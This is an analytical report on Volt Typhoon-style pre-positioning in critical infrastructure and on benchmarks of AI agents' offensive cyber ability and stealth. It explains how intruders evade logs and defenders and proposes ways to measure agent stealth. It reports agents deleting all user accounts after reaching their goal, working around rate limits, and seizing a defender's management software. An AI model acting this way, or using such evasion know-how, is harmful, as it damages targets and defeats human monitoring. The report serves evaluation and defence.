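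Long preparation therefore eases the trade-off but doesn't remove it. It makes a quick disruption possible, but the operators can't be sure how many of their routes still work or how much damage the disruption would do. Scattered outages of uncertain length are more plausible than a precise nationwide blackout. They might still help China if they delayed American forces by a few days.

### The Council on Foreign Relations' proposals

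Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, take the threat of disruption as established. They argue that China can threaten systems the United States needs in order to fight and govern, while Washington has neither adequate defenses nor a credible way to deter an attack. They make 18 recommendations in four groups:

- **See more of the campaigns.** Require major technology companies to share information, and put sensors on the systems that control vital infrastructure.
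- **Make the campaigns more expensive.** Direct US hacking operations at Chinese hackers and their infrastructure, seek more court-approved takedowns, and prepare sanctions and export controls.
- **Make networks easier to defend.** Hold manufacturers liable for insecure products, use AI tools to fix software before attackers exploit it, and set mandatory security standards for critical sectors.
- **Rebuild the government's capacity.** Restore, and later expand, the federal government's ability to carry out the other measures.

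The authors concede that China would still find ways in, and Segal acknowledges that some of the measures would be costly for industry or risk retaliation from Beijing. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat*, Ferren argues that US hacking operations cannot stop China's campaigns or even substantially reduce them, and he criticizes cuts to CISA's budget and staff. The report therefore treats such operations as a way to buy time for better defenses.

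Cary thinks some of the weakest victims could not defend themselves well enough to deter China within the next decade, because they face a military with tens of thousands of people working on the problem. This supports the proposal to make manufacturers liable, since a utility like Littleton has little chance of securing a firewall that shipped with a serious flaw.

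## Which skills does such an operation demand, and where does the effort go?

An operation like Volt Typhoon's draws on about ten skills, most of which an assessor could test separately. Some depend on knowledge that a person or an AI agent can learn in advance, such as how Windows records a sign-in. Some depend on resources (money, staff, time and equipment). Others depend on judgment, the ability to make good decisions from incomplete evidence about a particular network. A sponsor can give an agent a manual or a set of relays, but the agent has to supply the judgment itself.

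The descriptions of behavior in the table come mainly from the February 2024 advisory by CISA and its partners. The evidence on relays and on keeping operations separate comes from Lumen.

| Skill | Behavior that shows the need for it | Mainly rests on | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Looked up key administrators and users' habits before breaking in | Knowledge and resources | Little at first; later, stolen accounts |
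| Getting through an edge device | Exploited both published flaws and zero-days | Knowledge for published flaws, resources for zero-days | Research, relays |
| Building and rotating relays | Built a new chain in under two minutes | Resources | Getting through edge devices |
| Using stolen accounts as their owners would | May have avoided signing in outside working hours | Judgment | Inferring what is normal |
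| Inferring what is normal | Collected sign-in records for chosen users and periods | Judgment | Research, access to logs |
| Knowing what the logs record | Cleared some logs and left others | Knowledge | Research, administrator's rights |
| Restraint, including when to stop | Did little after obtaining passwords | Judgment | Inferring what is normal, knowing the logs |
| Keeping knowledge over months | Returned to the same administrator's browser after four months | Resources | Restraint, so that the access survives |
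| Understanding OT | Took diagrams of switchgear and control systems | Knowledge | Stolen accounts, kept knowledge |
| Keeping operations separate | Used each chain against only one target | Resources and judgment | Relays, kept knowledge |

### Research, entry and relays

A state group can buy much of the early work. DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* describes a Chinese security company that also works for the country's military and intelligence services. The company's tools include a "Critical Infrastructure Target Library" and catalogue millions of foreign internet addresses, domains and organizations. An operator with such a library knows which machines a utility exposes to the internet, but still has to find out who runs them and how those people work.

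Exploiting a published flaw in an edge device takes little skill when victims are slow to install updates, as many are. In attacks where the security company Sophos could identify the flaw, the break-in came a median of 322 days after the manufacturer's warning or fix (*Nowhere, man*, 2026). Attackers who want to use a zero-day need far more expertise to find one, or the money to buy one.

Even a well-equipped group often fails to get in. The joint advisory by the FBI, NSA and CNMF lists 23 examples of activity from 2018 to 2026 by QTFY, the contractor behind the QScan scanning system. Eight are failed attempts against targets including a children's hospital and a power company. The agencies chose the examples, so the true failure rate may be quite different.

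Relays depend mostly on enough devices and the software to manage them. The work can become routine. Lumen found that QTFY's scanning servers automatically rotated through blocks of internet addresses on a 30-day cycle.

### Behaving like the staff

Signing in with a stolen password is easy, but using the account as its owner would is harder, because the intruder has to know which machines the owner works on, with which tools and at what hours. The records that show this can be misleading, since a month of sign-ins might include a colleague covering for someone on holiday or a weekend spent replacing a server. The intruder has to decide which activity is routine, usually without anyone to ask.

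Knowing what the logs record depends more on general knowledge, because the default settings of Windows and common firewalls are public. Sophos found that some firewalls kept logs for only seven days by default, and in some cases for 24 hours. But organizations change those settings, and some copy their logs to another machine. An intruder who assumed that every site kept logs so briefly could be caught at one that kept copies for a year.

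Restraint is the hardest of these skills to observe, because the evidence consists of things the operators did not do. CISA does not report that they opened any of the saved connections they found at the water utility. They may have held back on purpose, tried and failed, or succeeded without leaving a record.

An assessor faces the same ambiguity, since an agent that stops because it is stuck leaves the same logs as one that stops out of caution. The test therefore has to include a moment when the agent could go further but has a reason to wait. For example, it might have an administrator's working login and then find a calendar entry showing that the administrator is away for two weeks. A patient agent would leave the account alone until the administrator came back.

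### Returning, understanding the equipment and keeping operations apart

An operator who returns after four months for a particular person's passwords needs a record of who that person is and what operators found on the last visit. The staff may change over five years, so this skill depends more on good records than on memory.

The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure* describes files on Expedition Cloud, a Chinese training platform built by a company called CyberPeace. The platform reproduces the networks of foreign power, energy transmission and transport organizations. A reconnaissance group maps the replica, and an attack group then uses the map to carry out an operation. The platform records their traffic and decisions so that analysts can replay the exercise and compare attempts. According to The Record, its designers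 valued these logs more than the training itself.

Dakota Cary, the SentinelOne adviser, told The Record that operators could practice on a copy of a real network before returning to it, which would shorten their time inside. The files specify no role for defenders, so a team could do well in these rehearsals without learning whether anyone would have noticed it. The files also do not identify the state customer, and the article does not connect the platform with Volt Typhoon.

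The best recent evidence on the skill of understanding OT comes from Dragos (2026). In 2025, Dragos saw a group it calls VOLTZITE use the software on engineers' workstations to extract configuration files and alarm data. The group was investigating which conditions would make an industrial process shut down. It had reached the workstations, at US pipeline operations, through devices that connect remote equipment over the mobile phone network. CISA's advisory treats VOLTZITE as another name for Volt Typhoon, but Dragos says only that the two share "technical overlaps."

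General engineering knowledge helps with this work, and much of it is in textbooks. But an operator also needs documents from the particular site, so this skill depends on stolen accounts.

Keeping operations separate requires a supply of fresh relays and a record of what the group has used where. It also requires discipline, which QTFY lacked despite its resources. The FBI, NSA and CNMF report that one Gmail account with the group's initials in its name received abuse complaints about two attacks, nine months apart. The group also put the letters "qt" in its domain names. An investigator who connected any of these with an attack could search for the others.

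### Measuring operational security and environment-specific tradecraft

Operational security can be measured as an operator's success in keeping a defender from noticing, tracing or identifying it. An assessor would fix the task, the network, the defender and the length of the operation, run it many times, and report three rates:

- how often the defender notices the intrusion
- how often the defender traces it to its source
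- how often the discovery of one operation exposes another by the same operator

Lower rates mean better operational security, but only against that defender. A deliberately careless operator should go through the same test, because if the defender misses that operator too, the low rates are due to a weak defender.

Environment-specific tradecraft is the degree to which an operator changes its methods to match what is normal in a particular network. Measuring it takes at least two networks, alike except in their normal activity. The assessor counts the share of the operator's actions that are normal in the network where it took them, then the share of the same actions that would have been normal in the other network:

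adaptation = share normal in its own network − share normal in the other network

Suppose administrators work only by day in an office network and only by night in a control room. An agent that always signs in by day matches the office baseline every time and the control room baseline never, so its average match is 50%. If the assessor swaps the baselines, the average is still 50%, so the agent scores zero for adaptation. An agent that signs in by day at the office and by night in the control room averages 100% with the correct baselines and 0% with them swapped, so it scores 100 percentage points. A real test would also compare tools, machines and the order of events.

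The control room also shows how an agent could have either quality without the other. One agent has good operational security but no environment-specific tradecraft. It follows the same cautious routine at every victim, using new relays each time, visiting rarely and leaving within minutes. Its daytime sign-ins are unusual for a night shift, but so few that the defender never looks into them. A second agent adapts well to the network but has poor operational security. It learns the shift pattern, signs in at midnight and uses the administrator's usual tools. However, it connects from a server that it has already used against three other utilities. When one of them publishes the server's address, the defender finds it in the control room's logs, and all four operations are exposed.

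### Is living off the land a mark of sophistication?

The security company ReliaQuest expresses the common view that more sophisticated groups are more likely to try to live off the land. *Survivalism*, by Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, provides some support for this. It examined almost 32 million samples of Windows malware to measure how often they use programs already on the machine. The average rate was 9.4% across the datasets and 26.3% for malware from advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled and persistent groups often linked to states. The rate for these groups was more than twice that for ordinary criminal malware.

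Even so, almost three quarters of the advanced groups' samples did not use built-in programs. The study also counted only malware, so it missed any intruder who signed in with a stolen password and brought no files.

Studies of whole attacks suggest that most attackers live off the land. Bitdefender analyzed 700,000 security incidents and found built-in tools in 84% of the major attacks, according to The Hacker News (2025). This figure is much higher than those in *Survivalism*, partly because an attack involves many actions and may count if just one of them uses a built-in tool. Bitdefender has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells a product that blocks such tools, but Sophos also found that attackers use them heavily. In Sophos's 661 cases, attackers used Remote Desktop inside the victim's network 66% of the time, and the 15 Windows programs they abused most were nearly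 the same as the year before.

Criminals, like spies, choose these tools to avoid detection. The leader of the BlackBasta ransomware group wrote in a message quoted by The Hacker News, "If we use standard utilities, we won't be detected."

Because 84% of major attacks use built-in tools, their use is weak evidence of who is behind an attack. Suppose states carry out 5% of major attacks and always use built-in tools, and other attackers use them 84% of the time. Learning that an attack involved built-in tools would then raise the probability that a state was responsible from 5% to only about 6%.

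The method can also be simple. The joint guide hosted by IC3 says CISA's red teams showed that an attacker could take over a domain with "little to no investment in tooling." Dragos' *Launched* (2026) reports that 56% of the company's penetration tests, in which specialists attack a client's network by agreement, abused built-in tools without setting off an alert. These testers are skilled, but they work under a contract and a deadline, so the results suggest that many networks would miss the same activity from a merely competent intruder.

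Volt Typhoon differs from criminals more in its discipline and the length of its operations than in its tools. Early in an intrusion, the two can look alike. Sophos found that attackers took a median of 3.4 hours to try to reach Active Directory. In the June 2021 intrusion that Secureworks investigated, Volt Typhoon had the password database after 90 minutes. But the median stay in Sophos's cases was three days, while Volt Typhoon has kept returning to some victims for years.

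Criminals launched 88% of ransomware outside the victim's local business hours, which Sophos defines as 8am to 6pm on weekdays. Random timing would have produced a figure of about 70%, because that much of the week falls outside those hours. The criminals presumably prefer nights and weekends because fewer people are there to stop them. Volt Typhoon's operators may instead have kept to working hours.

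Neither discipline nor a long stay is a reliable measure of skill. Volt Typhoon's discipline is uneven. Its operators have mistyped commands and set off an alert by running ordinary tools from a web server. The length of its stays also depends partly on its victims' defenses. Lasting nine months at a small utility with a flat network shows less skill than lasting that long at a large company with a team searching for intruders.

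Criminals may also be capable of patience but have no use for it, since a ransomware group earns nothing until it makes its demand. A state can pay people for years to maintain access that it may never use. The difference therefore lies partly in motive and funding, and a criminal group with a sponsor might behave much more like Volt Typhoon.

### Who does the work?

Public accounts of Volt Typhoon do not give the number of people working on its operations. The evidence is better on how work is divided in Chinese state hacking in general.

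One group may specialize in breaking in and then pass its access to another. While responding to incidents at US electric and water utilities, Dragos observed a group it calls SYLVANITE exploiting flaws in Ivanti products and stealing Active Directory logins. Dragos says it also directly observed SYLVANITE handing its access to VOLTZITE, which then moves toward the OT. If so, no single team needs all ten skills, and an AI agent with only a few of them could be useful to such an operation.

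Private companies do part of the work too. According to the FBI, NSA and CNMF, QTFY's members include former soldiers of the People's Liberation Army, who use their connections to win contracts and subcontracts for targeting critical infrastructure. QTFY's members have also traded attack code and access to victims' networks with freelance hackers. The group developed at least three platforms for managing hacked devices. Traces in its relay network suggest that Chinese government staff in several places used the network alongside QTFY's people. Uren adds that the army is a QTFY customer. None of this shows that Volt Typhoon bought from QTFY.

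The best-known prices come from another contractor, i-Soon, which charged Chinese agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, according to Axios' *U.S. indicts Chinese hackers in sweeping cyber espionage case* (2025). The FBI believes i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of China's two security ministries. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that customers paid extra if i-Soon also analyzed the contents. An analysis of i-Soon's leaked files, the Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community*, describes such contractors taking on tasks that state officers might consider low-level.

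These prices are for a finished result. They include profit and presumably the cost of failed attempts, and they don't separate the costs of research, entry and staying hidden. They also cover email espionage, which is a different job from keeping access to a water utility for five years.

Hiding the traffic takes a large share of Volt Typhoon's effort. Lumen's Mike Horka told Kapko that the short-lived relay chains and the clean-up represent "considerable effort devoted not even to get into their end targets" but to making the operations hard to discover and trace. CISA and its partners say that after the break-in, the group continues to spend resources on keeping its access and studying the victim's network. Neither source measures this effort in hours or money.

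Public data do not give a cost per phase for Volt Typhoon or any comparable operation. This makes it hard to judge AI by how much it lowers the cost of each phase of an attack, as Google DeepMind has proposed. Even the group's own financial records might not show what each phase cost, because many costs are shared. A database of scan results costs about the same whether it supports one intrusion or a hundred, so the cost of research per victim depends on how the total is divided.

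### Why the phases after entry weigh more

Ransomware attackers finish their work inside a network in days. In Sophos's cases, they took data out a little over three days after the attack began, and defenders detected the attack about two hours later. By then the attackers no longer needed to stay hidden, whereas a pre-positioned group has to stay hidden for as long as its government might want the access.

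An invented example shows how this changes the balance of work. Suppose a ransomware crew and a pre-positioned group each spend 40 hours of labor breaking in. The crew then spends another 40 hours inside. The pre-positioned group makes 20 visits over five years, each with four hours online and eight hours of preparation and note-taking, which adds up to 240 hours. Work after entry is then half of the crew's labor and 86% of the pre-positioned group's. An AI tool that halved the time to break in would save the crew 25% of its labor but the pre-positioned group only 7%.

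The cumulative risk of discovery also grows with each visit. If every visit carries a 3% chance of discovery, the group has a 54% chance of getting through all 20 unnoticed. If it lowers the risk to 1% per visit, that chance rises to 82%. For an attacker who needs only one visit, the same improvement raises the chance of going unnoticed from 97% to 99%. Small gains in stealth therefore help far more when a group has to keep coming back. The calculation treats the visits as independent, but a defender who learns from earlier oddities would make later visits riskier.

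Entry can still take the most effort in some operations. Lumen links Volt Typhoon to at least four zero-day campaigns, and finding one zero-day could take more time than the group spends on years of short visits to a single victim. But the group can use the same zero-day against many organizations, while it has to learn the habits of each network's staff separately.

The phases that take the most labor are not necessarily the hardest to automate. Volt Typhoon can replace an entire chain of relays in two minutes, which suggests that this task is mostly automated. Deciding whether to open a saved connection to a water plant takes seconds, but the group could lose five years of access if it decides wrongly.

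## What have tests shown about AI agents' ability to stay undetected?

AI agents can now break into well-built test networks without human help, but most tests don't measure whether a defender would have noticed. The few results on stealth suggest that agents have improved much less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. In one company's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found and exploited software flaws every time but avoided detection only about half the time.

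### Google DeepMind's 2025 framework

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2025) proposes judging AI by how much it reduces the time, money or expertise attackers need for each phase of an attack. The researchers started from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's threat analysts, and chose seven common types of attack. They used experts' estimates and Mandiant's records of real break-ins to identify which phases of the kill chain took the most time, money or expertise. They then tested a model on those phases, because AI could save attackers the most effort and money there.

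The seven types are phishing, malware, denial of service (overloading a website or network until it fails), intercepting other people's traffic, zero-day attacks and two ways of attacking web applications. A Volt Typhoon intrusion may begin with a zero-day attack, but none of the seven types covers long pre-positioning, in which the intruders keep returning for years. Rodriguez and colleagues did mention long-term attacks among the misuses that evaluators should assess.

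Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted 50 capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text. The tasks came from Pattern Labs, a testing company now called Irregular, which had kept them unpublished so that models could not have seen the answers in training. Gemini could enter 30 commands per task. It solved 11 of the 50, including only one of the 12 hardest.

It succeeded on 40% of the operational security tasks, which covered avoiding discovery, avoiding being traced and adapting to the surroundings. It succeeded on 30% of the malware-writing tasks, 11% of the reconnaissance tasks and 6.25% of the tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. If each task counted toward only one skill, these percentages can only mean that it completed 6 of 15 operational security tasks and 1 of 16 exploitation tasks.

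So the gap comes from about five tasks, and it may reflect their format more than skill at hiding. Gemini often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations on failed methods. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that Gemini did better on operational security because those tasks depended less on long sequences of exact commands. An intrusion that lasts for years would require many such sequences.

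They concluded that the model could moderately help attackers keep their access unnoticed. They also found that AI evaluations of the time often left out evasion and persistence and covered exploitation much more.

### Exploitation has improved faster than evasion

Models have since become much better than Gemini 2.0 Flash at breaking into systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up.

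Irregular still tests evasion separately. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on three sets of tests. The "atomic" tasks are short, and each tests one area. CyScenarioBench has longer, multi-stage attacks. FrontierCyber uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws, so the model may have to discover a new one.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
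|---|---|---|
| Atomic: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on every measure except avoiding detection. It found several zero-days that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system. Being better at breaking in therefore doesn't seem to automatically make a model better at staying undetected.

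However, the evasion result is based on few tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 atomic tasks at least once. It never failed in the other two areas, so the two tasks it never solved must both be evasion tasks. If there were six evasion tasks, for example, those two alone would have limited its average to 67%. The flat score could therefore come from a couple of very hard tasks or from a general weakness.

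Irregular also doesn't explain in its article what the agents had to evade. Rodriguez and colleagues wrote that the company's earlier evasion tasks involved operating undetected by security software such as EDR. The tasks have probably changed since, so the 52% can't be compared directly with Gemini's 40%.

OpenAI's definition of "Critical" hacking ability does not mention avoiding detection. A model meets it if it can develop working zero-day attacks against many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only the goal. Some of these targets have staff watching for intruders, so stealth may be necessary in practice, but a model could meet the first condition even if its attacks were detected.

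### StealthBench

*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) measures how discreetly agents work as well as whether they succeed. Dawson and Wood are security researchers who had used AI agents in bug-bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws in their systems. They had seen the agents make mistakes that a careful human tester would avoid. One agent found a secret key to a company's service, then included it in a file it uploaded to the same company. This left the key in the company's server logs, and somebody replaced it within hours.

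Dawson and Wood took 11 such incidents and built 14 tasks from them. Each task is a small web application with a security flaw, and an agent can exploit the flaw either discreetly or carelessly. The agent has up to 50 steps to obtain a flag. The mistakes fall into six groups:

- leaking stolen logins or keys
- deleting or damaging the target's data
- setting off defenses with too many requests
- leaving identifying details in the target's records
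- mixing private working notes into files meant for others
- taking unnecessary actions

Three AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, decided by majority vote whether each run was clean. Each model judged the full record of the run against written criteria for that task.

The results, published in July 2026, cover eight models and 771 runs. The agents solved the task in 68.4% of runs and solved it cleanly in 43.8%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, solved it cleanly in 53.8%. The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, includes only the runs in which the agent solved the task.

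| Model | Runs | Solved | Solved cleanly | Clean share of solved runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 117 | 81% | 54% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 92% | 53% | 57% |
| GLM 5.2 | 119 | 87% | 50% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 112 | 65% | 41% | 63% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 70 | 47% | 40% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 59% | 36% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 64% | 35% | 55% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 115 | 41% | 35% | 85% |
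| All | 771 | 68% | 44% | 64% |

The headline figure of 43.8% combines two abilities, finding the flaw and working cleanly. A run that fails at either one lowers the figure equally. Among solved runs, almost two thirds were clean.

Trinity and Nemotron appear stealthiest in the last column, but they also solved the fewest tasks. Some tasks are easy to solve cleanly, and a weak model may solve few others. Four tasks accounted for 33 of Trinity's 40 clean solutions.

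Whether a run was clean depended more on the task than on the model. On one task, every run by every model was successful and clean. On four others, no run was clean, even though the agents solved one of them 70% of the time. Dawson and Wood explain that the easiest way to solve the clean tasks happened to involve no risky steps. The agents seem to have used the first method that worked, and whether that method was discreet was largely a matter of luck.

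In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task by changing an existing user's permissions to obtain the flag, but then went on to delete all five user accounts. Dawson and Wood examined eight careless solutions closely and found other agents that continued after they had what they needed. Some also tried to get around a limit on the number of requests instead of treating it as a possible sign that the target's defenses had reacted. An operator on a long intrusion would need to watch for such signs and stop once they had what they needed. Dawson and Wood chose the eight runs because the agents had explained their reasoning in detail, so the runs don't show how common the problem is.

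### What StealthBench measures

The agents' instructions were to investigate a service, find a flaw and recover the flag, with no mention of stealth. The benchmark therefore measures what agents do by default. A human tester with the same instructions and no reason to hide might also take the quickest route. A state operator would tell an agent to stay hidden, and StealthBench doesn't measure how much that would help. Dawson and Wood say the agents in their real bug-bounty work made such mistakes even when told not to, but they did not test this in the benchmark.

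Some of the criteria also have little to do with detection. For example, mixing working notes into a report is a serious mistake for a hired tester, but an intruder doesn't send the victim a report. Deleting user accounts, however, is both harmful and likely to attract attention.

The benchmark has no working detection system. The AI judges read every command an agent entered and its written reasoning, which a real defender would never see. A judge might object to a step that would not set off an alarm, or approve one that would set one off immediately. Dawson and Wood list a comparison with EDR software as future work.

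All three judges were also among the models tested. There is no obvious sign that they favored themselves. They didn't know which model had produced each run, and they finished second, third and joint last. But models with similar training may overlook the same mistakes. All three judges agreed on 88% of runs, which shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but no human experts checked whether their verdicts were correct.

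The setup may have held some models back. GPT-5.6 Sol had to run with its reasoning turned off to use the benchmark's tools, so its tie for last place is weak evidence of its ability. The test software also stopped any command after 30 seconds, but some request limits required a 60-second wait. This conflict may have pushed agents toward workarounds.

Dawson and Wood did not test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5 refused to take part, and they chose not to work around refusals. Several of the models they tested were already behind the leading models that summer. AISI estimated in July that GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

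StealthBench's tasks are small web applications that an agent attacks only once. They include no Windows domain and no staff whose habits an agent could imitate. The benchmark is good evidence that in mid-2026 agents often worked carelessly unless something prompted them to be careful, but it provides much less evidence about whether they could imitate an administrator for months.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

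AISI tests agents on whole networks. In a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), one of the institute's range designers explained that it had begun building its own cyber ranges because capture-the-flag puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly. The new ranges were to have realistic layouts and defensive tools.

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that takes human professionals about 20 hours. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports the first successful results, from April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" business networks once it had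 access.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then matched those 3 successes in 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview managed 6, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only 10 attempts each, part of the difference could be chance. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That range simulates an industrial control system, so it is the closest of these ranges to the OT that US agencies fear Volt Typhoon could disrupt.

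Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on December 1, 2026, is much harder than The Last Ones. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), its network has stronger security, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The network represents a fictional company that does sensitive research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

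The agents began on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, and had no login for the company's network. They had to obtain the password hash of the main administrator's account in the research division. Volt Typhoon's operators seek the same kind of data when they copy a victim's password database.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
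| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest successful run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

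*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the agents forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be at a real company. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, which would normally make them refuse such work. A misconfigured router let the agents make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI also turned off some Windows protections, including one that guards stored logins, because they didn't work well on simulated computers. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so the easier conditions don't fully explain the two newer models' success.

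### What a range without defenders leaves unknown

Zero Energy had automated security software on its computers, but no person or AI system to respond to an intrusion. The agents were told only to get the hash, and they faced no penalty for setting off an alert. Their success shows that the software didn't stop them, but not whether or when a person reading the alerts would have noticed an attack.

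If a security team had a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in each hour of activity, a run of 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would have about a 20% chance of finishing unnoticed. For a run of 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, the chance would be about 1%. The scores don't show the real hourly risk, which could be far higher or lower, or whether the slower model is harder to notice.

It is also unknown how the agents would act if alerts had consequences. An agent that had to avoid them might succeed just as often but take longer, or it might fail because its best methods all triggered alerts. A test in which a defender locked a stolen account would also show whether the agent could find another way in or would reveal itself by trying.

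For some attackers, speed could make up for a lack of stealth. The median dwell time in Mandiant's cases was 14 days, about 22 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of about 15 hours. A criminal gang that worked that fast would finish before most victims noticed anything, but a pre-positioned intruder would gain much less from speed.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, the earlier example of 20 visits over five years, with 80 hours online in total, would cost about $870. It is still unclear whether an agent could complete all 20 visits without a defender noticing.

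The range could not have tested how well an agent blends in, even with a defender watching, because it had no real users whose normal activity an agent could imitate. Zorz adds that it also lacked cloud services and the old, forgotten systems found on most company networks. The agents started from a machine full of hacking tools and built more as they went, so they had little need to live off the land.

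### AI attackers against AI defenders

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 experiments in which attackers based on Claude Opus 4.6 faced AI defenders on a network. Each attacker had instructions based on MITRE's description of one of five real groups, including Russia's Sandworm and North Korea's Lazarus. Another, Russia's APT29, is known for long, stealthy stays. Volt Typhoon was not one of the five groups.

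The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and used that time to change passwords and tighten settings. It then watched alerts and sign-in records and could block addresses, lock accounts or cut off services. Each experiment lasted about six hours.

The results depended on the network. The attackers took over between 2 and 12 machines in each of the 10 experiments on a simulated business network, but the defenders won or forced a stalemate in all 10 on a simulated military network. This was true regardless of which group the attacker imitated or which model ran the defense.

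In 8 of the 10 business experiments, the attackers took over Velociraptor, the software the defender used to examine and manage computers, and sent commands to other machines through it. Their instructions about the groups did not mention doing this. The tactic is a form of living off the land and resembles Volt Typhoon's use of its victims' management platforms. An AI agent may therefore use the victim's tools because they are the most convenient way to control many machines, without intending to hide.

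Balassone and colleagues counted a network as compromised if the attacker gained control of its domain or spread to at least three machines. An attacker could do either even if the defender noticed, so these victories don't show that the attackers went undetected. They recorded the time to detection separately.

The defenders' success on the military network is also hard to interpret. In earlier work that the study cites, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours to take over a military-grade range, compared with 4 hours for a business one. If the study's military network was similar to that range, five and a half hours may have been too short for the attackers to succeed even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers had stopped finding new approaches well before the end and were scanning the same machines repeatedly.

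That earlier work also found that adding an AI defender cut attackers' success rates by 0% to 55%, depending on the experiment. A success rate measured on an undefended range might therefore stay the same with a defender present, or it might be far too high. Alias Robotics, the company that led the study, sells AI security products and supplied one of the two defenders, so it has an interest in showing that both sides need AI.

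### AISI's test of its own cloud systems

AISI has also tested AI agents against real monitoring. Its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a two-week exercise on a copy of its research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The copy had the same defenses as the original but no real data. The agent started with an ordinary researcher's access to one machine and tried to reach other people's data or steal their logins.

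One model found a chain of five steps that let an ordinary user get into colleagues' work and data without the colleagues doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in model usage. AISI has since fixed the flaw.

Two monitoring systems were running during the exercise, and they gave different results:

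| Monitoring system | What it flagged |
|---|---|
| A basic commercial alerting service | None of the agent's activity |
| A more advanced system that scans the cloud environment and has a small sensor on each machine | Some of the more aggressive activity, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions and unexpected traffic leaving the test environment |

If AISI had used only the basic service, the agent would have appeared to go completely undetected. The advanced system detected it while it was operating, but AISI does not say how soon the alerts came, how many false alarms came with them, or whether they would have led anyone to stop the attack. The copy also had no ordinary users, so traffic that looks unexpected there might be harder to spot on a busy platform.

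Repeated attempts to gain access are an obvious target for a monitoring system. Volt Typhoon's operators probably avoid them by cracking stolen hashes on their own computers. AISI does not report telling its agent to avoid detection, so the alerts may reflect the same lack of care that StealthBench found. An agent told that each failed attempt could expose it might have made fewer, leaving the more advanced monitoring system less to flag.

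## Have state operators used AI in intrusions of this kind?

State-linked groups have used AI to explore networks they had broken into, sort stolen logins, keep their access and build tools to hide their traffic. But the documented cases are mainly espionage, and in most of them the intruders moved fast and took a lot of data. None shows AI helping an intruder stay hidden inside a utility for years. AI developers report most of these cases, and they would have trouble detecting an intrusion of that kind.

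### Vietnamese infrastructure

The case closest to Volt Typhoon in its choice of targets became public in August 2025. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, reported that a Chinese group had used Claude for nine months in a campaign against critical infrastructure in Vietnam. The group appears to have broken into major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems.

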